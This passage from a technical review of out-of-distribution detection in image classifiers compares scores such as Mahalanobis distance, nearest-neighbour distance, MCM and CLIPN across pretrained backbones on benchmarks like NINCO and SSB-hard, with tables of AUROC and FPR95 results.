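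In their harder test, Barkley and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as the known data, with SSB-hard and NINCO as the near outliers. As before, the backbones were frozen and the detectors had no labels.

| DINOv3 backbone | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.4 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Base | 79.5 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
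| Large | 86.5 | 85.5 | 90.8 | 91.0 |

Going from the small to the large backbone added 15 to 30 points, and the average gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. This is reasonable for these two scores on DINOv3, but the NINCO results below show that it can't safely be extended to other scores or kinds of pretraining.

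The 86.5% is above the ceiling of about 79% that contamination puts on SSB-hard, but that ceiling applies when all thousand ImageNet classes are known. When only 200 are known, many of the contaminating objects belong to none of them and are therefore outliers.

DINO features are still unreliable for detecting outliers that resemble the training data. Frozen DINOv2 features averaged 65.1% on held-out classes of single-domain datasets, far below the 95.2% in the CIFAR comparison. The two scores come from different tasks, since CIFAR's classes look much less alike than those of a single-domain dataset.

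### What pretraining adds on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested networks that classify ImageNet's thousand classes, some pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels and fine-tuned on ImageNet, others trained on ImageNet alone. They measured the FPR95 for each of NINCO's 64 outlier classes and averaged the results. The networks include seven pairs with closely matching designs, in which one network had the extra pretraining and the other did not. Each network's best score is the one, out of eleven, with the lowest average FPR95.

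| Network | Softmax, pretrained | Softmax, ImageNet only | Best score, pretrained | Best score, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, larger images | 51.9 | 69.5 | 27.5 | 57.1 |
| Swin V2-B | 51.1 | 69.9 | 37.4 | 60.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 47.2 | 64.7 | 40.5 | 58.6 |
| BiT | 67.8 | 78.8 | 40.7 | 64.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 50.7 | 65.3 | 45.4 | 54.4 |
| DeiT3-B, larger images | 61.8 | 67.3 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
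| DeiT3-B, smaller images | 64.8 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 61.9 |

Pretraining reduced the share of accepted outliers for every pair, by 6 to 19 points with softmax and by 9 to 30 points with the best score. The best-score columns are somewhat optimistic because choosing the best score requires knowing the outliers.

Pretraining also made the networks more accurate, which alone would help the softmax score. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the better outlier detection. The BiT network classified 82.3% of ImageNet images correctly, fewer than several of the networks without pretraining. Yet with ViM, a score that combines class outputs with unusual directions in the features, it accepted only 40.7% of the outliers, compared with 53.7% for the best network trained on ImageNet alone.

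More training data and higher accuracy don't guarantee better outlier detection. An EfficientNet-B7 trained with 300 million extra images from Google's JFT collection was 86.8% accurate, compared with 84.9% for the version trained without them. But it accepted slightly more outliers, 55.7% compared with 53.7%, when each model used the detection score that worked best for it.

The choice of score still mattered a great deal for the strongest backbone, the pretrained ViT-B. Mahalanobis distance accepted 27.5% of the outliers and nearest-neighbour distance accepted 62.7%, although both used the same features. This suggests that good representations do not make detectors interchangeable. On Swin V2, pretraining barely improved Mahalanobis distance, which accepted 62.8% of the outliers with pretraining and 63.9% without it. Judged by Mahalanobis distance alone, pretraining on ImageNet-21k would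 seem nearly useless for Swin V2 and extremely valuable for ViT-B.

### Outlier classes present in and absent from ImageNet-21k

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked which of NINCO's 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21k. They found 55 that do and 9 that don't. If pretraining helps mainly because it covers the outliers, the benefit should be much larger for the 55. Averaged over the seven pairs above, the reduction in accepted outliers, in percentage points, was:

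| Score | 9 classes absent from ImageNet-21k | 55 classes present in ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 13.9 | 13.3 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance is an input's distance to the closest class mean minus its distance to the global mean. With this score, the benefit was nearly the same for covered and absent classes. With softmax, the benefit was twice as large for covered classes as for absent ones, and with ordinary Mahalanobis distance it was larger for absent classes.

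Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups, but they advise caution because the groups differ in size and difficulty. The nine classes that pretraining hadn't covered are also too few to settle whether the groups differ. Still, pretraining clearly helped with those nine, and leakage of the outlier labels can't explain that improvement. With Mahalanobis distance, the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet accepted 56.6% of the outliers from these classes, while the pretrained one accepted 31.7%.

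The Galápagos fur seal is an opposite case. A transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal category, classified 92% of the pictures as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. But after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has a sea lion class but no fur seal class, the best detector in the study accepted 98% of the fur seal pictures as in-distribution. It also accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, 84% of the doughnuts and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which the network tended to confuse with barn spiders, bagels and burritos.

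The fur seal result shows that a detector can fail on an outlier class even when that class was among its pretraining labels. The images contained enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions, and pretraining could teach a network to extract it. Either fine-tuning weakened the distinction because it no longer helped with the training task, or the features kept it but the score gave it too little weight. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

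### Held-out birds, cars and aircraft

Vaze and colleagues introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test the detection of new classes without the other differences that come with a new dataset. It includes three fine-grained datasets, CUB (200 bird species), Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. Some classes are treated as known, and the benchmark divides the unseen classes into easy and hard groups. For ImageNet, the easy and hard groups come from the larger ImageNet collection and differ in how close their categories are to the thousand known classes. SSB-hard comes from the hard group.

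The bird, car and aircraft splits are similar to the adjacent outliers discussed earlier, except that their classes were chosen by similarity instead of at random. Wang and colleagues later tested ResNet-50 classifiers trained on the labels of the known classes. They used the maximum logit score, which is the largest class output before the softmax, and treated low values as anomalous.

| Known data | AUROC, easy classes | AUROC, hard classes |
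|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 94.0 | 82.2 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 90.7 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet | 80.3 | 75.1 |

The supervised ResNet-50 baseline of Yang, Yu and Desell had an AUROC of 69.2% on random held-out classes of Stanford Cars, well below that of even the hard group here. They used a different score, different splits and much smaller images, so held-out car models may be easier to detect than the 69.2% suggests.

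Progress since then has been slow. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) trains a classifier with mixed images and distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The method improved on Vaze and colleagues' results for birds, cars and aircraft by only 1 to 2 points.

Training the classifier with extra images as examples of outliers made detection worse. When Wang and colleagues used photographs of places, the AUROC on the hard birds fell from 79.3% to 73.8%. With a large collection of varied internet photographs, it fell to 70.3% on the hard birds and from 82.2% to 71.3% on the hard cars. Learning to reject a picture of a kitchen probably doesn't help a network detect that a bird belongs to an unfamiliar species.

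None of these comparisons varies the pretraining while keeping the rest of the detector fixed. They show that classifiers trained on in-distribution labels can detect many held-out fine-grained classes, but not how much the pretraining labels contribute.

The ImageNet figures need particular care because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 53.4% of a sample from the easy group. If the network gave those images the same scores as other in-distribution images, its AUROC could not exceed about 73%. Its AUROC was 80.3%, so the contaminated images must score as more anomalous than ordinary ImageNet images in at least 63% of pairs. The known object is presumably small or in the background in many of the contaminated images.

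### Accuracy and training method

Vaze and colleagues argued that a classifier's accuracy on its known classes is a good guide to how well it detects new ones. On small benchmarks, where they trained on some classes of a dataset and held out others, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Across architectures on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones, and among ResNets it was nearly perfect. They suggest that a more accurate classifier also has better calibrated probabilities, so it is less confident about unfamiliar objects.

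Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this more strictly. They compared 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, so neither architecture nor dataset could explain the differences. The networks differed in their training methods, which included contrastive learning followed by supervised training of the classification layer. Krumpl and colleagues evaluated 21 detection scores on eight sets of outliers, two of which, SSB-hard and NINCO, contained near outliers.

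The ResNet-50s' detection improved with accuracy up to the original network's 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, higher accuracy didn't reliably improve detection (the correlation was −0.08). Over all the networks, the correlation was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe a rise followed by a decline, and they found the same pattern for near outliers. A correlation of −0.08 is so weak that "a rise followed by a plateau" might be a better description.

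They attribute the decline to aggressive training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest class outputs, so known inputs and outliers overlap more. Detection worsened more with scores based on class outputs than with those based on the geometry of the features.

An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the damage may depend on the kind of outlier. With small networks trained from scratch, MixUp reduced the maximum logit score's average AUROC from 94.4% to 86.6% on outliers from other datasets. When the outliers were new object classes, mostly from the same or a similar dataset, the average rose slightly, from 90.3% to 90.7%. A training method can therefore lower AUROC on a standard benchmark without making held-out classes harder to detect.

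*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares scores across convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers. For near outliers, the scores that performed best on convolutional networks used the margin between class outputs. On the transformers, the best scores measured how badly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an input. The ranking of the scores correlated with how tightly the features cluster by class (coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70).

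Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this relationship to choose detection scores for a network without using any outliers. They trained a predictor on one convolutional architecture and used it to shortlist scores for another. The shortlists came 55–80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single fixed choice did, although this comparison used only the best score on each shortlist.

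### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far combines a frozen backbone pretrained on class labels with random held-out classes from a single dataset. Such an experiment would most directly show whether pretraining with labels prevents the failures that Yang, Yu and Desell found in detectors built without labels.

The usual examples of pretrained models failing on held-out classes don't fill this gap, because CLIPN learned from captions and DINOv2 learned without labels.

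The closest experiments each lack one part of the combination:

| Experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Google ViT, frozen, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | The outliers come from a second dataset |
| ImageNet-21k transformer, frozen, with a few labelled CIFAR-10 images | The detector learns from known outliers, which also come from a second dataset |
| ImageNet-21k networks on NINCO | The networks are fine-tuned, and the outliers come from other collections |
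| ResNet-50 classifiers on held-out birds, cars and aircraft | The networks learn the in-distribution labels, and no comparison isolates pretraining |

Given the results on CIFAR and NINCO, class-label pretraining would probably help with some held-out classes, especially if the pretraining labels make similar distinctions. These results give little reason to expect the same for facial expressions, which object labels rarely describe. Someone could test this without training a new backbone by running the images from the Adjacent OOD benchmark through a public ImageNet-21k checkpoint and computing nearest-neighbour distances on the same random splits.

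## Information in the features that the score does not use

The main alternative explanation to label blindness is that the features separate the outliers from the known classes, but the score doesn't use the difference. The clearest evidence comes from applying several scores to the same frozen features.

### ImageNet backbones with and without labels

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, compared backbones pretrained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which span a thousand classes. One ResNet-50 learned to predict the class labels, and three others learned without labels, using the self-supervised methods BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2. The researchers froze each network, trained a linear head on CIFAR-10, and scored inputs by maximum softmax probability.

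They tested whether a detector would reject PT-OOD (pre-trained OOD) data, their term for outliers that resemble the backbone's pretraining data. Their main example is ImageNet-30, which contains test photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, minus any that overlap with the known data. They also tested outliers unlike the pretraining data, including CIFAR-100, and repeated the tests using nearest-neighbour distance on the frozen features, which doesn't involve the head. The table gives the AUROCs.

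| ResNet-50 pretrained with | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, nearest neighbour | ImageNet-30, softmax | ImageNet-30, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 88.3 | 81.6 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| BYOL | 86.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| SwAV | 85.0 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
| MoCo v2 | 84.8 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 |

With the softmax score, MoCo v2 was 3.5 points behind the labelled backbone on CIFAR-100 but 26.4 points behind on ImageNet-30. Differences in accuracy can't explain this, because the heads on both backbones classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the heads on BYOL and SwAV did slightly better.

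When CIFAR-100 was the known data, MoCo v2's features contained enough information to separate it from ImageNet-30, since nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 100%. Softmax reached only 49.2% on the same features, which on its own would suggest label blindness. GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, had an AUROC of 17.2%. Reversing its ranking would have given 82.8%, but nobody could have known to reverse it without seeing outliers.

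Miyai and colleagues suggest that pretraining on class labels groups each ImageNet class compactly, away from the regions where the new head is confident, while self-supervised pretraining spreads the same images more widely, so some land in those regions. They illustrate this with a schematic drawing, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis. The advantage of labels shrank with a three-layer head, as the labelled backbone's AUROC on ImageNet-30 fell to 84.8% and MoCo v2's rose to 73.2%.

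The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of labels in general. The labelled ResNet-50 had a newer training recipe, and its labels included the classes that later served as outliers. On iNaturalist nature photographs that contain no ImageNet classes, SwAV matched it (87.5% and 87.3%), though MoCo v2 still scored lower, at 73.8%.

### What nearest-neighbour distance may have detected

The perfect scores on ImageNet-30 may have little to do with image classes. Miyai and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224, which blurred them, while the ImageNet photographs are sharp. Nearest-neighbour distance could separate the two sets by sharpness alone.

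The CIFAR-100 results support this suspicion. Those images were originally the same size as the CIFAR-10 images, and nearest-neighbour distance did worse than softmax on them for every backbone. Mahalanobis distance did worse still, with AUROCs between 73% and 77%.

The same pattern appeared when the known data were ordinary photographs, so resolution doesn't fully explain it. With Food-101 as the known data and ImageNet-30 as the outliers, MoCo v2's AUROC was 68.7% with softmax and 99.8% with nearest-neighbour distance. With Caltech-101, a collection of photographed objects, and outliers from 20 other ImageNet classes, the figures were 85.4% and 96.4%.

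These pairs still differ in more than their labels, since photographs of food come from a different source and show different scenes. ImageNet-30 is not an adjacent set for any of the known datasets. The experiments show that softmax can fail to reflect a large difference in frozen features, but not that the features separate held-out classes of a single dataset.

ViM, which uses both class outputs and features, did well on both kinds of outlier. Its AUROC was about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-30 for all four backbones. Fine-tuning the whole network also helped on ImageNet-30, raising MoCo v2's softmax AUROC from 69.4% to 93.0%.

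### CLIP with a linear head

CLIP's image features behaved like the self-supervised ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, a linear head on CLIP's ResNet-50 detected ImageNet-30 with an AUROC of 61.1%, lower than with any other backbone in the table. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same features reached 98.9%.

A larger CLIP transformer classified CIFAR-100 more accurately than a transformer pretrained on class labels (82.4% versus 80.3%), but its softmax AUROC on ImageNet-30 was 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for the label-pretrained transformer. OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion image-text pairs, reached 73.5%.

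Captions are also labels that people supplied, so pretraining with labels doesn't by itself make softmax reliable. These tests used only CLIP's image features with a newly trained head. They did not cover detectors that compare images with the names of the known classes.

### Held-out expressions on frozen ImageNet features

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, came close to running the missing experiment, with outliers from the same dataset as the known data and a frozen backbone pretrained on class labels. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. One of their datasets, RaFD, has 8,040 photographs of faces annotated with the person, the expression and the camera angle. They held out one value of an attribute, such as one expression, treated all the others as known, and averaged the results over three choices of held-out value.

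Researchers scored the test images by nearest-neighbour distance. They also trained a linear classifier on both known inputs and outliers to see whether the features contained information that distinguishes the two.

| Attribute with a held-out value | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, linear classifier shown outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RaFD, camera angle | 97.7 | 100 |
| RaFD, person | 97.5 | 99.9 |
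| RaFD, expression | 54.7 | 82.2 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 50.1 | 84.5 |
| CelebA, beard style | 61.0 | 91.5 |

The same features and score detect an unfamiliar person almost perfectly but perform close to chance on an unfamiliar expression. The linear classifier's 82.2% nevertheless implies, by Fano's inequality, that the features carry at least 0.12 of the 1 bit needed to separate equal numbers of known and held-out expressions. The nearest-neighbour result alone gives a lower bound of only about 0.002 bits.

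If the researchers split RaFD by image rather than by person, the classifier was trained on other images of the people in the test set, so 82.2% may be too high for new faces. That figure is also well below the classifier's result for people and camera angles. The backbone may therefore have lost some information about expressions, while the score did not use much of what remained.

The comparison with two other kinds of training supports this mixed explanation:

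| Features | Expression, nearest neighbour | Expression, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CSI, contrastive training on the known faces without labels | 49.7 | 64.5 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, frozen | 54.7 | 82.2 |
| Backbone fine-tuned on the known expressions | 70.8 | 97.9 |
| Backbone fine-tuned on people's names | 55.3 | 84.5 |

The CSI features and the frozen ImageNet features perform almost equally badly when scored by nearest-neighbour distance, but the linear classifier shows that the ImageNet features are much more informative. A detector trained without labels and a pretrained one can therefore have similar AUROCs for different reasons.

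Fine-tuning on the known expressions improved both columns, but nearest-neighbour distance still fell 27 points short of the linear classifier. Labels for the wrong attribute barely helped, which fits the earlier example of Ann and Carl, where the task determined who was the outlier.

### How irrelevant variation hides an outlier

Reiss and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model in which the features have $d$ independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1 for known inputs. Outliers differ only in the first coordinate, where their mean is $\Delta$. The detector scores an input by its squared distance from the centre, $\lVert z\rVert^2$.

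For known inputs, the score has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For outliers, it has mean $d+\Delta^2$ and variance $2d+4\Delta^2$. The gap between the means stays the same as coordinates are added, but the random spread grows with $\sqrt d$. If the threshold lies $y$ standard deviations above the mean for known inputs, then for large $d$,

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{outlier})-P(\text{reject}\mid\text{known})\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\,e^{-y^2/2}$$

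With $\Delta=4$, the detector's AUROC falls from 99.5% with one coordinate to about 77% with 100 and about 60% with 1,000. A linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 99.8% regardless of how many others there are. This failure is the reverse of label blindness, because the features contain the relevant information but also so much irrelevant information that the detector fails. Reiss and colleagues call such features over-expressive.

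The same pattern appeared in a table of medical measurements, where the task was to detect diabetes after training on healthy patients only. Nearest-neighbour detection improved as the four most relevant measurements were added, then got worse with each of the remaining four.

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that no single foundation model's features can suit every detection task, because a detector needs the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This is a good argument against relying on one score that uses no labels for every task, but a weaker argument against rich features, since labels or a better score can select the relevant attributes afterwards.

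Larger models also don't necessarily add irrelevant variation faster than relevant variation. For example, larger DINOv3 backbones made detectors that don't use labels much better at rejecting near outliers for ImageNet. Those outliers were new kinds of object, which such backbones tend to represent prominently. Larger backbones may not help as much with detecting a new expression.

### Covariance in the Mahalanobis distance

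Mahalanobis distance doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant coordinates. If $v_i$ are the directions along which the features vary independently and $\lambda_i$ are the variances, the squared distance to the mean of class $c$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\left(v_i^\top(z-\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

For known inputs measured from their own class mean, each term averages about 1, whether or not the direction is related to the classes. The rescaling therefore gives all coordinates equal weight, as in the simple model.

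Ren and colleagues found that, in a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 outliers stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked ordinary in the others, which contributed much of the total score. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 75.0%. Relative Mahalanobis distance raised it to 81.1%, because subtracting the distance to the global mean nearly cancels the contribution of directions in which all the classes have the same mean.

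The correction also helped on frozen features, again with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers:

| Frozen backbone | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| BiT | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| CLIP | 71.4 | 81.8 |

Both scores use the same features, so the gains must come from better use of the information in them.

Keeping only the high-variance directions is not a permanent fix for the distance, because it would discard the most useful part of some backbones' features. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the score from different sets of directions. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best mainly with the low-variance ones, while other networks needed only a few high-variance directions, or most of them.

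### The length of the feature vector

The length of $z$ can also dominate the score. Müller and Hein studied a Swin V2 transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Inputs with longer vectors got higher Mahalanobis scores, whether or not they were outliers.

Many outliers in NINCO had short feature vectors, so the detector accepted 58.2% of them at the usual threshold. Rescaling every vector to length one reduced this to 31.3%. Rescaling cannot add information to the features, so the original score must have failed to use some of the information they already contained.

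Simple synthetic images, such as an all-black square, also tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. The unscaled detector failed on 10 of 17 kinds of these images, accepting more than 10% of each, but it failed on none after rescaling.

This helps explain why pretraining had seemed almost useless for Mahalanobis distance on Swin V2. The table gives the average FPR95 over five sets of outliers:

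| Swin V2-B | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with rescaled features |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 47.9 | 40.1 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 41.6 | 26.7 |

The benefit of pretraining more than doubles, from 6.3 to 13.4 points, once the score ignores length.

Janiak and colleagues generalised the rescaling to $z/\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, where $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives them all length one. They chose $\beta$ for each network from the geometry of its in-distribution features. Across 12 networks, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with raw features, 36.0% with length-one features and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The best $\beta$ depended on both the network and the outliers, so in-distribution data alone can't always identify it.

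### Information in earlier layers

A detector normally uses only the last layer, but earlier layers may contain information that the last one lacks. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of backbone with ImageNet as the known data. They passed each layer's features through the network's final classification or projection layer, then computed a softmax confidence. For CLIP-like models, they used text embeddings of the ImageNet class names as the classes.

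Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that a single earlier layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP the most and supervised transformers hardly at all. To choose the layers without using outliers, the researchers took the combination whose scores on unlabelled known images had the lowest entropy.

For one CLIP transformer, this reduced the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. The effect depended heavily on the outliers. The FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% for pictures of textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% for one of the two sets of scenes. Early layers mostly respond to surface patterns, which would help more with textures than with a new class of object.

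The weak results of single layers don't prove that those layers lack information, because the network's final layer was never trained to use their features. Still, earlier layers look unpromising for facial expressions, which were easiest to decode from the last block of the network that Schwartz and colleagues trained to recognize identity.

### Whether supervised classifiers answer the wrong question

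Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fix the basic problem, which is that the scores don't measure whether an input belongs to a new class. A distance score measures how far the features are from those seen in training, and softmax measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose.

Softmax confidence can be low on in-distribution images and high on outliers. ImageNet contains many pictures that each show several objects, which makes a classifier uncertain even though they are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues used only these pictures as the in-distribution data, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. Classifiers were also so confident about pictures of striped textures, which were outliers, that detection was close to chance.

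One study divided the errors of distance scores into two main parts. It trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of both known inputs and outliers, and attributed the classifier's remaining errors to features that don't separate the groups. It then used examples of both groups to find the 32, 64, 128 or 256 most useful directions, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. On networks trained on ImageNet, this selection raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

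This is strong evidence that irrelevant variation causes many of the errors. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs, so no one could have chosen them in advance for a deployed detector. The gap between the score and a classifier trained on the outliers therefore overstates how much a better score could improve detection in practice.

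Li and colleagues call the linear classifier's errors irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might find a difference that a linear one misses. Their argument about a small network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks has the same problem. The network's Mahalanobis AUROC on dogs was 53.7%, and dogs overlapped with cats in a plot of the two main directions of its features. The network may well have had no reason to learn the difference between cats and dogs, but the other directions could still contain it.

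Scale reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. With the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below perfect, and the best ordinary score did worse. Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally helps. They attribute the especially strong results of networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k partly to ImageNet-OOD coming from the same collection.

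A practical reply is that a score can be useful even if it measures something other than whether an input is out of distribution. For example, ResNet-50 classifiers detected many held-out birds, cars and aircraft. Balachandran adds that some apparent limits come from faulty benchmarks, and sees this point as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument.

The alternative that Li and colleagues recommend is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this requires some assumption about the outliers:

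$$\frac{P(\text{outlier}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{outlier})\,P(\text{outlier})}{p(x\mid\text{known})\,P(\text{known})}$$

They use an example to show that a better model of the known data can be a worse detector. Known inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. An accurate model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks larger values as more anomalous and has an AUROC of 92.1%.

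But if the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still have an AUROC of 85.5%, while the inaccurate model's would fall to 7.9%. The inaccurate model does better only when its centre is shifted away from the outliers. Someone building a detector without knowing where the outliers lie therefore has good reason to prefer the accurate model.

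## Models pretrained with image captions

CLIP did badly when Miyai and colleagues put a linear head on its image features, but that test did not use CLIP's text encoder, a network that turns a phrase into a vector in the same space as the image features. With the text encoder, a detector can compare an image with the names of the known classes without any training images from the task.

### Matching images to class names

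Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced the standard method, maximum concept matching (MCM). The builder writes a phrase $t_i$ for each of the $K$ known classes, such as "this is a photo of a dog". If $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder, the similarity $\ell_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. MCM applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$ to the similarities and takes the largest value. Written so that a higher number means a more anomalous input, the score is

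$$\ell_i(x)=\frac{f(x)^\top g(t_i)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_i)\rVert},\qquad s_{MCM}(x)=1-\max_i\frac{e^{\ell_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\ell_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The class names are the in-distribution labels here, so a class missing from the list is an outlier even if its name appeared in thousands of CLIP's training captions.

MCM rejects far outliers very well. When Ming and colleagues used plants, scenes and textures as outliers, the average AUROC was 99.9% for Stanford Cars and 99.4% for Food-101. It was 91.5% for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so fewer images are clearly unlike all of them.

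Model size matters more when the outliers are closer to the known data. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) tests the same score with ImageNet as the known data and NINCO as the outliers. The AUROC was 72.4% for a base-size CLIP transformer and 83.4% for one that had about twenty times as many parameters and was also trained on more captions.

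They then used the largest model to compare detectors with different access to the in-distribution labels:

| Detector on the largest CLIP model | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 outliers | ImageNet known, NINCO outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Image features only, nearest neighbour | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Class names, MCM | 94.2 | 83.4 |
| Class names, linear head trained on guessed labels | 95.0 | 88.7 |
| Labelled images, linear head | 96.3 | 90.4 |

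CLIP guessed the labels by assigning each unlabelled training image to the closest class name. Both linear heads used the energy score, which is computed from all the class outputs. On these data, using class names gave most of the improvement that labelled images would have given. On NINCO, though, the names did not help MCM, and results improved only when the same names were used in a different way.

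Pretraining on class labels still did better on NINCO. Linear heads on three backbones pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels reached 95.2% to 95.9%, although those labels cover 55 of NINCO's 64 classes.

### CLIPN's learned "no"

MCM can only measure how well an image fits the known names. Measuring the opposite with phrases such as "a photo without a dog" is difficult with CLIP. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's similarities for dog pictures hardly distinguished that phrase from "a photo of a dog".

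CLIPN adds a second text encoder to CLIP for negated phrases. This encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder and learns from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images. Training pushes an image away from the negated version of its own caption and towards the negated captions of other images. The image encoder and the original text encoder stay frozen.

For each known class $c$, CLIPN computes the ordinary softmax probability $p_c$ and the probability $q_c$ that the negated phrase fits the image better than the plain one. Wang, Li and colleagues propose two scores. Competing-to-win uses $q_c$ for the likeliest class only. Agree-to-differ gives an extra "unknown" class the probability

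$$p_{unknown}=1-\sum_c(1-q_c)\,p_c=\sum_c p_c\,q_c$$

which is the average "no", weighted by how likely each class is. Suppose the likeliest of three classes has $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$, and the other two have $p=0.3$ and $p=0.2$, both with $q=0.9$. Competing-to-win gives 0.2, so it accepts the image. Agree-to-differ gives 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.55, which is more than any known class has, so it rejects the image.

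On held-out classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, agree-to-differ had AUROCs of 90.1% and 82.5%, compared with 85.6% and 74.8% for softmax on the same CLIP model. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that they don't know how well CLIPN works on specialised data such as medical or satellite images.

### Held-out expressions, cars and dishes

Yang, Yu and Desell ran the published CLIPN weights on their Adjacent OOD benchmark. The table gives the AUROC with its spread over three splits, and the FPR95 in brackets.

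| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50, softmax | 70.8 ± 0.3 (88.2) | 69.2 ± 0.9 (88.8) | 78.8 ± 1.2 (81.1) |
| CLIPN, softmax | 58.7 ± 4.4 (95.9) | 76.5 ± 1.4 (75.4) | 80.5 ± 1.6 (74.0) |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | 47.0 ± 1.4 (97.3) | 65.0 ± 5.1 (69.4) | 70.9 ± 2.9 (69.1) |
| CLIPN, agree-to-differ | 44.2 ± 1.4 (97.5) | 81.1 ± 4.3 (56.6) | 84.9 ± 0.2 (53.9) |

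Agree-to-differ used no images from the task, yet it beat a network trained on labelled images of the known classes by 12 points on Cars and 6 on Food. This shows that pretrained models can sometimes detect adjacent outliers.

On Faces, CLIPN did worse than the supervised network whichever of the three scores it used, and it did worst with agree-to-differ. All three scores use the same image features, but adding the learned "no" raised the AUROC by more than 4 points on Cars and Food and lowered it by 14.5 points on Faces. At least part of the failure on Faces therefore comes from the text side of the detector rather than from missing information in the image features.

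### Whether the captions explain the failure

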